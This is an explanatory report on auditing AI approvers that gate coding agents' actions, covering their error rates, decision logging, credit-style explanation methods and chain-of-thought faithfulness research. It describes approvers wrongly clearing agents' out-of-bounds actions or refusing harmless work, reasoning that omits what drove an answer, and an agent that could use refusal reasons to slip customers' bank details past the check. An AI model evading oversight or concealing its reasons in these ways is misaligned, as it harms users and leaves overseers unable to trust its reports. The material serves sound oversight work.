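Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. Its automated approver, Auto-review, considers only actions that would cross those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the volumes with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

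The reviewer is itself an agent. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives tool outputs and the visible messages of the agent it reviews. Anthropic withholds both from its classifier. The reviewer can also run read-only checks. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. It reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove an action unsafe. A user can override a recent refusal to allow one retry of the same action, but Auto-review examines the retry too.

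Codex keeps more about approvals than Claude Code does. Its reviewer returns a rationale with each decision, and Codex stores transcripts of the review sessions on the user's machine by default. These rationales may not be true, but they helped Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain some wrong approvals in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave three coding agents maintenance tasks whose requests left out some limit on what the agent could touch, such as whose files it could delete. They recorded the agents' proposed actions, then added the missing limits to the requests and had the approvers judge the same actions again. Codex still approved 17 of 84 out-of-bounds actions. Saved rationales showed that the reviewer had relied on low risk or reversibility in six of the 17 cases. In ten others, the researchers had no complete rationale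 and could not determine the cause.

An auditor also cannot count on recovering a missing explanation by running the approver again. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 out-of-bounds actions three times, with the original requests, and approved 13, then 10, then 16.

### One hundred harmful actions in 100,000

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it refused 0.4% of harmless actions. The classifier approved 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

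Suppose the classifier reviews 100,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful, a proportion invented for illustration. Using the 17% miss rate,

$$\text{mistaken refusals} = 99{,}900 \times 0.004 \approx 400$$

$$\text{harmful actions refused} = 100 \times 0.83 = 83$$

$$\text{harmful actions approved} = 100 \times 0.17 = 17$$

Of the 483 refusals, 400 (83%) are mistakes. An auditor who read every refusal would find all of those mistakes but none of the 17 harmful actions that went ahead. Those 17 are among roughly 99,500 approvals, or about one in 5,900. A better classifier would miss fewer harmful actions, but any it did miss would still be among the approvals.

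The share of refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on how common harmful actions are. It would be 98% if 10 in 100,000 actions were harmful, and 32% if 1,000 were. The table shows the share under other published error rates, with harmful actions held at 100 in 100,000.

| Source of the error rates | Harmless actions refused | Harmful actions refused | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
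| Anthropic on Claude Code, real overreach | 400 | 83 | 17 |
| Anthropic on Claude Code, synthetic data transfers | 400 | 94 | 6 |
| Trębacz and colleagues on Codex, synthetic overreach | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Yang and colleagues on Claude Code, vague requests | 36,500 | 46 | 54 |
| Yang and colleagues on Codex, vague requests | 10,300 | 7 | 93 |

Differences between the rows reflect the tests as well as the products. Codex's figure of 900 comes from requests that users had approved, 0.9% of which Auto-review refused. Some of those refusals may have been right, because people pay little attention to prompts. The figures from vague requests do not describe ordinary traffic. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions in that study, 132 broke only limits that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs, so the approvers could not apply them. When the researchers stated the limits, Claude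 Code's miss rate on the recorded actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of mistaken refusals fell from 42% to 2%. An operator should measure error rates on its own agents' work before relying on any row.

Counts of refusals are also easy to misread. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a business software company, included an auto mode denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but mistaken refusals alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless actions, a session in which it reviews 26 of them has a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto would have to examine the refusals to know whether they were correct.

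### A graded scheme

Given this arithmetic, a log of refusals alone is not enough, but an operator does not need a full record of every file lookup. The operator can keep a short entry for every decision and a full record where a mistake would be serious, would be informative or would otherwise go unnoticed.

| Decision | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Routine approval | A minimal entry |
| Refusal | A full record |
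| Override by a person | A full record, linked to the decision it reversed |
| Timeout or missing verdict | A full record, labelled separately from refusals |
| Narrowed permission | A full record with both the requested and the permitted version |
| Approval of an irreversible action | A full record |
| Random share of the remaining approvals | A full record |

A minimal entry needs an identifier for the call, the time, the tool, the policy version, the answer and what gave it (a rule, the classifier or a person). Such entries supply the totals for calculating any error rate. A telemetry event in Cline, another coding agent, comes close. Its main attributes are the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and whether the approval was automatic. These are enough for counting, but the last doesn't identify which rule or model approved the call.

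Refusals are worth recording in full, even though most may be mistaken, because they are few and operators can correct their causes. For example, an out-of-date contact list that blocks the accountant once will block them every quarter until someone updates it. Overrides are also informative, because either the approver or the person who overruled it was probably wrong.

Timeouts and missing verdicts need their own label because recording them as refusals can make a broken approver look strict. When Yang and colleagues substituted a stronger model in Claude Code's classifier, it approved one of 24 out-of-bounds actions, compared with ten for the default model. But the stronger model had declined to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when there is no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23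 to 134.

A narrowed permission resembles a lender's counteroffer or a cut in a card limit. If the approver itself removed the bank details and let the rest of the spreadsheet go, recording only "approved" would hide that it refused the original. The operator should also make a full record when someone grants or withdraws a standing permission. In an interactive Claude Code session, choosing not to be asked again about a command creates a rule that can approve hundreds of later calls. Those calls then appear in telemetry only as "config".

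The operator should list in advance the tools and actions to treat as irreversible when recording approvals, including sending email. If the approver judged reversibility case by case, an action whose danger it underestimated could also go without a full record. The record should include the words that the approver took as authorisation, because in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something in the session for the user's consent.

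### How much a random sample can find

A random sample of approvals is the only part of the scheme that can reveal kinds of harm nobody thought to list, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. A 1% sample of the approvals in the example would contain about 995 records and have only a 16% chance of including any of the 17 harmful actions. If the auditor found no harmful actions in the sample, the harmful rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 actions, under the usual statistical rule (an upper limit of about 3/n after n clean records). Ruling out a rate above 17 in 99,500 would take roughly 17,600 clean records. A small sample can therefore expose a serious breakdown, but it cannot confirm that an approver performs as well as its published rates.

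Harmful approvals appear to be more common among actions on which the classifier's two stages disagreed. Anthropic reports that the first stage, a quick filter, on its own flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real overreach. The second stage reviews only flagged actions, so the rest of the 17% miss rate must come from actions it cleared. In the example, those cleared actions would include about 10 of the 17 harmful approvals and about 8,100 harmless ones, or one harmful action in 780, compared with one in about 13,900 among approvals that the filter never flagged. These estimates rest on the same 52 cases, so they are only a rough guide. If the vendor made the first stage's answer available, an operator could also keep a full record of every approval on which two stages or reviewers disagreed. The documented fields of Claude Code's denial event and permission telemetry do not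 include that answer.

### Cost, privacy and storage

Suppose 5,000 of the approvals in the example are irreversible and none overlap with the 8,100 disagreements. With the 483 refusals and a 1% sample of the remaining approvals, the operator would keep about 14,400 full records, plus any overrides and timeouts. At an assumed 50 kilobytes each, the 14,400 records would take up about 720 megabytes, compared with 5 gigabytes for full records of all 100,000 actions. Most companies could easily afford to store either amount.

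Reading the records costs far more. At three minutes each, a person would need 5,000 hours to read all 100,000, but about 67 hours to read only the refusals and the random sample. Most of the other full records would go unread until someone needed them to investigate a complaint or an incident.

Privacy is the strongest argument against recording everything in full. A careless record of the refused email would copy the customers' bank details into a log that more people might be able to open. Full records of approvals would also document much of the office manager's working day, and a random sample would include employees nobody suspects. Claude Code's telemetry omits prompts and tool arguments by default. If an organisation includes the arguments, Claude Code cuts individual values at 512 characters, which limits the exposure but may remove the part that mattered. For the spreadsheet, the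 operator could record which columns led to the refusal and leave out the rows.

Some harmful approvals are discovered only after days or weeks, when the approver may no longer give the same answer to the same call. An operator could keep full records of everything for a short period, then reduce the routine ones to minimal entries unless someone has complained. This would preserve evidence about approvals that looked harmless at the time, but a breach during that period would expose all the full records.

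## Finding the factors behind a scored decision

A full record of a refusal is useful only if the recorded reason produced the decision. When the approver is a scoring model, someone has to work out that reason from a total score. Lenders have long done this, and the law largely lets them choose their methods.

### Two comparisons on one scorecard

Suppose a lender's scorecard adds up points for credit history, employment and utilisation (the share of available credit an applicant is already using). The pass mark is 95. An applicant gets 20 points for credit history, 10 for employment and 15 for utilisation, a total of 45, so the lender refuses the application.

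To find which factor hurt the applicant most, the lender needs to compare these points with a reference case, meaning an approved or average case. Ten points for employment, for example, might be typical. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the official comments on Regulation B describe two reference cases: the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average of all applicants. For each factor, the lender subtracts the applicant's points from the average, and the largest shortfalls become the reasons the lender gives for the refusal.

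| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Utilisation | 15 | 40 | 25 | 42 | 27 |
| Employment | 10 | 22 | 12 | 45 | 35 |
| Total | 45 | 97 | 52 | 137 | 92 |

Compared with people who just passed, this applicant falls furthest short on utilisation and least short on employment. Compared with all applicants, the order reverses. A letter with two reasons would list utilisation and credit history under the first comparison, or employment and credit history under the second.

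The orders differ because people who barely passed also tend to have weak employment records, averaging only 22 points. A weak employment record didn't stop them from getting credit, so it does little to explain why the lender approved them and refused this applicant. It does set this applicant apart from applicants in general, many of whom passed easily. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) notes that lenders may also use other methods with substantially similar results. But the comments' own examples can put the same three factors in opposite orders, so it is hard to say what counts as similar.

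Comparing with applicants who barely passed is usually better, because a notice has to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The same applies to agents. If most of a company's email is internal, a comparison with all its email would put "recipient outside the company" first among the reasons for refusing the customer spreadsheet. The office manager can't change that, since the accountant works elsewhere. Emails that barely passed would probably include many to outsiders, so comparing with those would rank the bank details higher.

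### Shapley values

A scorecard only adds points, so each shortfall can be traced to one factor. Many newer models have interactions, meaning the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose late payments alone would raise an applicant's risk score by 1 compared with an approved applicant's, and high card balances alone would raise it by 2, but the two together raise it by 5. Neither factor alone accounts for the extra 2.

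In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a score, the rule starts from the approved applicant's values and switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount its switch raises the score across all possible orders. If late payments switch first, they add 1 and balances then add 4. If balances switch first, they add 2 and late payments then add 3. The Shapley values are therefore 2 for late payments and 3 for balances.

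For a set K of n factors, the Shapley value of factor k is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq K\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here S is a group of factors that have already switched, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the score when only those factors have the refused applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the two scores. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, but those conditions concern how to divide a total, and do not establish that the factors with the largest Shapley values are the principal reasons for a refusal.

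### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo adapted the method to credit refusals in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They start with a model that estimates an applicant's probability of default, p. The lender refuses anyone whose p is above a cut-off. They convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at an even chance and rises as default becomes more likely. They then choose an approved reference case and run the model on every combination of its values and the refused applicant's. From these runs they calculate each factor's Shapley value, and they give the factors with the largest values as the reasons for refusal. This takes 1,024 runs with ten factors and about a million with twenty, which they still consider practical.

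A test of the procedure used a neural network trained on simulated records of credit card customers. The model used ten factors and refused applicants whose estimated risk of default was above 25%. The reference case was an imaginary applicant at the 75th percentile of each factor, with a risk of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%. The age of that person's credit history accounted for 59.5% of the difference in log-odds between the two, and recent credit enquiries for another 31.2%.

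The applicant was barely over the cut-off, so those two reasons are less clear than they look. Of the 3.24 difference in log-odds from the reference case, only about 0.22 lay above the cut-off. The other 93% was a difference between acceptable levels of risk. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference case close to the cut-off, since the notice is supposed to show where the applicant fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including the point on the boundary nearest to the applicant, which would show the smallest changes needed for approval. But that point differs from one applicant to the next, which makes it harder to explain to customers, and the boundary is itself an estimate.

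Another refused applicant, with a risk of 85.8%, shows why grouping overlapping factors matters. Three of the model's ten factors measured late payment. When the researchers treated all ten separately, the largest contributions came from the number of accounts that had been late in the past year (1.85), the amount currently past due (1.71) and the age of the credit history (1.57). A notice with two reasons would therefore have cited late payment twice and left out credit history. When the researchers grouped the three late-payment factors, the group contributed 4.48 and credit history 1.79, so two reasons would have covered both.

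Grouping factors also avoids impossible combinations. If the procedure switches each factor separately, it runs the model on imaginary people who have a large amount past due but no late accounts. The training data contained no such people, so the model's scores for them are unreliable. An agent's approver can have the same problem if it scores both "attachment contains customer data" and "number of customers listed". Switching only one of them could produce an attachment that lists 900 customers but contains no customer data.

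### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

After calculating the reasons for a decision, a lender or operator should check whether they are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what produced it. The usual way is to change the model's input and see whether the score changes as the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues show that three published measures based on this method can contradict one another.

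Infidelity is the average squared difference between the value an explanation gives each factor and the actual fall in the score when that factor is removed, so lower is better. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the factors the explanation ranks highest are kept, so lower is again better. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those factors are removed, so higher is better.

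The example is a model with four yes-or-no factors and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one factor at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations of that score, measuring the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of each one's top two factors.

| Values given to the four factors | Top two factors | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
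| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure (in bold). The explanation that matches the single removals perfectly is worst on the other two. Keeping only its top two factors leaves a score of 1 out of 20, because this model responds mainly to combinations of factors.

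Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to the explanations themselves, because a list of factors can mean either that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. For a given model, one can be true and the other false. They rewrote eight published measures in a common form and found that the measures differed in which inputs they compared, what they counted as a good response and how they combined the results. So a supplier's statement that its explanations score well for faithfulness means little unless the supplier names the measure and explains why it suits the purpose.

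By one measure, the Wells Fargo procedure always picks the best possible notice of a given length, but this is true by construction because the measure ranks notices by the same Shapley values the procedure uses to select them. An auditor should therefore test an explanation with a measure that does not rely on the method that produced it.

### When two factors count only together

In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley's rule splits the joint effect, giving 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting delinquency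 or enquiries. If the credit bureau had reported the utilisation wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

The same arithmetic can apply to the accountant's email. Suppose the approver scores four features and refuses any email with more than a 1% estimated chance of harm. An email with none of the features has log-odds of −11. Bank details and an outside recipient add 4 when both are present, but neither adds anything alone. A long list of customers adds 3, and an address with no earlier mail adds 2.5. The accountant's email has all four features, which gives it log-odds of −1.5, or an estimated 18% chance of harm.

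| Feature | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this feature changes | Chance of harm after that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details in the attachment | 2 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Recipient outside the company | 2 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Many customers listed | 3 | 3 | 1.1% |
| No earlier mail to the address | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.8% |

If the agent removed the bank details, the approver would let the email through. A notice based on the two largest Shapley values would instead name the long list and the new address. Even an agent with no bad intent could follow those reasons by cutting the list to a few customers and sending the accountant a harmless message first. The estimated chance of harm would then fall below 0.1%, and those few customers' bank details would leave the company.

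Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. Suppose the score adds 4 if the attachment contains either bank details or passport numbers, and the file contains both. Removing either one leaves the 4 points in place, so this method gives both zero weight. Shapley's rule gives each 2. Shanklin and colleagues therefore stop short of recommending that reasons be chosen by single changes.

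An operator can record both the Shapley value and the effect of the single change for each feature. The 16 runs that produce the Shapley values for four features already include the four single changes, so the second set of numbers needs no extra runs. If the two numbers for a feature differ widely, an auditor can tell that the feature interacts with another.

The ranking of factors also depends on the reference case. The table compares the spreadsheet email with an email that has none of the four features. If the operator instead compared it with an approved email to a new outside address, such as the one with the redacted file, both emails would have an outside recipient and a new address. The bank details would then get the full 4 and the long list 3, so even a notice based on Shapley values would name the bank details first.

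### The 2023 test of explanation tools

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the largest public test of such tools on credit refusals more than three years ago with researchers at Stanford's business school. Seven companies took part in the wider study, and five completed the task of finding reasons for refusals. The researchers also included four open-source tools. The products may have changed since then, so the results are better evidence about how to test tools than about which to buy.

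Each tool had to identify the four main factors behind the refusal of each of 3,000 credit card applicants. The records came from a national credit bureau and covered 2009 to 2017. An applicant counted as refused if one of the study's models estimated the risk of default at above 10%. The study's four models ranged from a logistic regression with a few dozen inputs to a neural network with several hundred.

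Blattner and colleagues tested fidelity, their word for faithfulness, in two ways. In the matching test, they looked for other applicants who resembled a refused applicant on the four named factors. If the model would have accepted many of these people, something other than the four factors must have mattered. In the change test, they moved the four factors in the applicant's favour and counted how many refusals turned into approvals. For comparison, they repeated both tests with factors chosen at random.

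Most of the tools were versions of SHAP or LIME. SHAP is software that approximates Shapley values. LIME fits a simple linear model to the area around one applicant and takes the reasons from that model. The table gives averages for the four tools that picked the largest positive SHAP values and the three that used LIME.

| Model and test | SHAP, largest positive values | LIME | Random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
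| Complex models: matched applicants the model would accept (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: refusals reversed by the changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: matched applicants the model would accept | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: refusals reversed by the changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, the SHAP tools were clearly better, and LIME did little better than chance. Implementation details also mattered. Two other tools used SHAP but ranked factors by the size of their effect regardless of direction, so they could name a factor that had helped the applicant. On the matching test, the model would have accepted 15% to 24% of the people who resembled the refused applicants on the factors these two tools named.

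On the logistic regression, LIME did worse than SHAP when the researchers held the named factors constant and varied the others, but better when they did the reverse. Shanklin and colleagues constructed this kind of conflict between tests, and here it appears with real credit records. The averages cover only a few tools, and some SHAP tools did very well on this model, so the result doesn't show that LIME is better for simple models.

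The researchers also measured consistency, or how often two tools named the same factors for the same applicant. On the complex models, two tools based on the largest positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.79 factors out of four, and two LIME tools shared 0.31. When the researchers grouped related factors into 14 categories, such as loan balance and credit utilisation, the averages rose to 2.25 and 1.51. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) recommends grouping partly for this reason. But high agreement after grouping is weak evidence that the reasons are right, because agreement rose most among the tools with the worst fidelity, and two tools are more likely to agree by accident when there are fewer categories.

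Changing the model changed the reasons much more. Only about 30% of the factors SHAP named for an applicant were the same across the two complex models. A company that replaces its approver's scoring model should expect different reasons, even if the new model refuses most of the same actions.

The test could not show that a tool's four factors were the correct ones, because nobody knew the true reasons. It could only show that one tool did better than another, or better than chance. The data provider had also masked the names of some factors, so the study could not examine how lenders turn factors into the phrases on a notice. The published results don't identify the companies.

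FinRegLab left open whether a notice should disclose interactions between factors. In its example, a model treats late mortgage payments as a much greater risk on a large mortgage than on a small one. Naming the combination would describe the model more precisely, but borrowers might conclude that they should pay down the mortgage first, even if that made them late on other loans. An agent's decision record can name the combination without this drawback, even if the notice doesn't, because its readers are auditors.

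### Choosing among approved cases

Many lenders now use gradient-boosted models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Nair and colleagues had doubts about explaining tree models because their scores change in jumps, so two nearly identical applicants get different scores if they fall on opposite sides of a jump. The jumps may be small when a model combines many trees, and Agus Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo researchers, has since applied the Shapley method to such models.

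In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated applicants, so they knew the true risk formula. They grouped the factors into six blocks, such as delinquency and revolving credit (chiefly credit cards). They compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed, chosen either at random or because the model's trees treated them most like the refused applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true formula changed it for about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of reference cases affected the leading reason far more than the model's errors did.

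The table shows one applicant, whom the researchers picked as an extreme case. This person had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit.

| | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation in the group | 53% | 27% |
| Share of the group with a late account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
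| Contribution of the credit file's age | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Both comparison groups fit the description "applicants who just passed", but they led to different top reasons. The random group used as much of its credit as the applicant did, so utilisation explained none of the difference in score, and delinquency was the top reason. Everyone in the similar group had been late with a payment, like the applicant, so delinquency explained less and revolving credit was the top reason. If the lender recorded only "applicants who just passed", an auditor could not reproduce its reasons.

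The age of the credit file is an odd reason in this case, because the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. It ranked second in the comparison with the random group because the researchers built their simulation so that a young file lowers the risk for people who use much of their credit. "Length of credit history" would describe the model accurately, but few readers would guess that the history was too long.

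The results also show a limit of grouping. The revolving credit block contains the credit limit, balance and utilisation, and Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a lender can't tell from a large contribution by the block which of the three to name. Similarly, if an agent's record used a block called "attachment contents", the operator couldn't tell whether the names, addresses or bank details caused a refusal. An operator should group features that can't vary independently but keep apart those the agent can change separately.

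Sudjianto and Burakov's paper is mainly about a different quantity, how much a factor changes the odds of default once everything else about the applicant is known. If an applicant's risk is 10% before a lender sees the card balances and 20% afterwards, the balances have multiplied the odds by 2.25. They distinguish this from the reasons for a refusal, which explain the model's score. An approver may give a feature many points even if it adds little evidence of harm. In that case, a decision record that lists the feature as a reason is correct, and the fault is in the model.

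### What the record has to state

An operator that chose its method after seeing each decision could usually find one that gave a presentable reason. It should therefore fix the reference case, the grouping and the treatment of interactions in advance, and each record should state them. For the accountant's email, the entries might be:

| Choice | Entry in the decision record |
|---|---|
| Reference case | The 50 most recent approved emails to new outside addresses, with their identifiers |
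| Grouping | Bank details scored separately from names and addresses; number of customers grouped with file size |
| Interactions | Shapley values over all combinations of groups, plus the effect of changing each group alone; bank details add to the score only when the recipient is outside the company |

The record also needs every feature's value, the total score, the cut-off and the model version. With these and a stored copy of the model, an auditor can repeat the calculation with a different reference case and see whether the leading reason changes. If it does, the stated reason depends on the choice of reference case as well as on the email. Without a copy of the model, the auditor can only judge whether the stated reason sounds plausible.

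The same calculation can explain an approval if the reference case is a refused action. The features with the largest contributions are then those that kept the score below the cut-off. If the approver let the full spreadsheet through, the main reason might be that the company had written to the address before, which an auditor could see was a poor reason to release bank details.

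## Testing the reasons an AI reviewer gives

Under the CFPB's official comments, the reasons in a loan refusal notice must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that the loan officer actually reviewed. An auditor can apply this rule more strictly to a language model than to a person, because software can store the exact text the model received. For example, auto mode's classifier doesn't see what the agent has read. If it gave "bank details in the attachment" as its reason for refusing the accountant's email, that reason could fail, because the only support for it in the classifier's input might be a file name.

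Many false reasons would pass, though. A reviewer that received the whole spreadsheet could refuse the email because the accountant's address was unfamiliar, then cite the bank details as its reason. That reason would meet the standard for loan officers because it relates to something in the input, but it would misstate why the email didn't go out.

### People misreport their reasons too

The rule for loan officers assumes that people who have read a file know which parts of it led to their decision, but psychologists have good evidence that they often don't. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.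 In several other experiments, people's accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. This suggests that people often explain a choice by drawing on general ideas about what makes a good reason for it.

In experiments on "choice blindness", participants even explained choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 2005). In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Some of their explanations cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

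Neither experiment involved professionals with written criteria, and a loan officer who follows a checklist probably gives better reasons than a shopper does. But an operator who sends doubtful actions to a person in the hope of more accurate reasons may not get them.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model's rationale can come from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, or from a summary it writes afterwards. Only the chain of thought is written early enough to affect the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often the chain of thought mentions a known influence on the answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7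 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so an auditor can't assume that a long rationale is complete.

Whether a model discloses an influence also seems to depend on the kind of influence. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An approver with the same pattern would usually report an attempt to mislead it but omit an innocent detail that had determined its decision.

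The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with a different argument. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) used a second language model to edit ideas in a question, then compared the ideas whose edits changed the answer with those the explanation cited. Some explanations hid the effect of social bias, and some on medical questions were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

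Other evidence favours models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to similar questions, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the results on hints, since an explanation can contain useful information and still omit the main influence on the answer.

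Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that reasoning needn't be complete to be useful for oversight. A model doing long multiplication can leave out 2 × 2 = 4, and a reader who knows that fact can still follow the rest. A decision record must meet a higher standard, because the omitted step could be the principal reason.

Written reasoning is likely to be most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, and newer models need it less. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out any steps. Models that predicted text better after their initial training did better at this, and some architecture changes also helped. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further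 evidence for the link between text prediction and this ability, and asks all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models, which would help operators choose a reviewer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the same ability in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI and AISI both conclude that models are becoming harder to oversee.

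Most approval decisions are far easier than those mathematics problems. A person could see within seconds that a file of bank details shouldn't go to an outsider, so a recent model probably doesn't need written reasoning to refuse the email. Its written rationale may still be accurate, but an auditor can't assume that the model relied on it to reach the decision.

Further training may make a reviewer's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models on which they tried to repair earlier damage. But a company that buys access to a reviewer usually can't retrain it, and would still need a way to test the result of any retraining.

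### Language models that explain credit decisions

Researchers have also tested how well language models explain credit decisions. In most of these tests, a separate scoring model makes the decision, so researchers can check the explanation against that model. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) found that language models' own rankings of the important factors generally agreed poorly with rankings calculated from the scoring model.

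Giving a language model the calculated factors helps, but its explanation can still misstate them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gave language models the SHAP values behind decisions in four datasets. On the German Credit data, Mistral Large was correct about the applicant's details 90% of the time, the direction of a factor's effect 81% of the time, and the factor's rank 72% of the time. Across models, 43% of the errors about direction came from three entries that sound bad for the applicant but improved the score: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". The models apparently relied on what usually counts against a borrower, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants relied on plausible causes to explain their own choices.

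Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe an extreme case. An applicant with an income of $92,000 requested a $92,000 loan, and the scoring system estimated a 94% risk of default, with the size of the loan by far the largest factor. The language model's explanation omitted the loan size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had lowered the estimate. The researchers used Phi-2, a very small model, and audited only this case, so the result gives no error rate. It does show that giving a model the correct factors and telling it to explain them, as their prompt did, is not a sufficient safeguard.

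Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically, before anyone sees such an explanation, that it mentions only factors that were supplied, gives the direction of each factor's effect correctly, and includes the largest factor. A lender can run these checks because it has the calculated factors. When a language model makes the decision itself, nobody has such a list, so the operator has to run experiments to find out which factors mattered.

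### The rerun test

Asking a second language model whether each rationale is correct would be cheaper, but may be unreliable. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested this on refusals by fixed rules, where a program can work out the true reasons. Three judge models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. An explanation that contained a true reason outscored one that didn't only about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The strongest judge did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would reverse the refusal. An operator can test that directly by changing the input and running the reviewer again.

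Nobody can make a loan officer forget an applicant's late payments and decide afresh, but a model can process the same request without them. The test has four steps:

1. Store the exact input, including the policy, the user's request, the proposed call and anything else the reviewer received, with the model version and settings.
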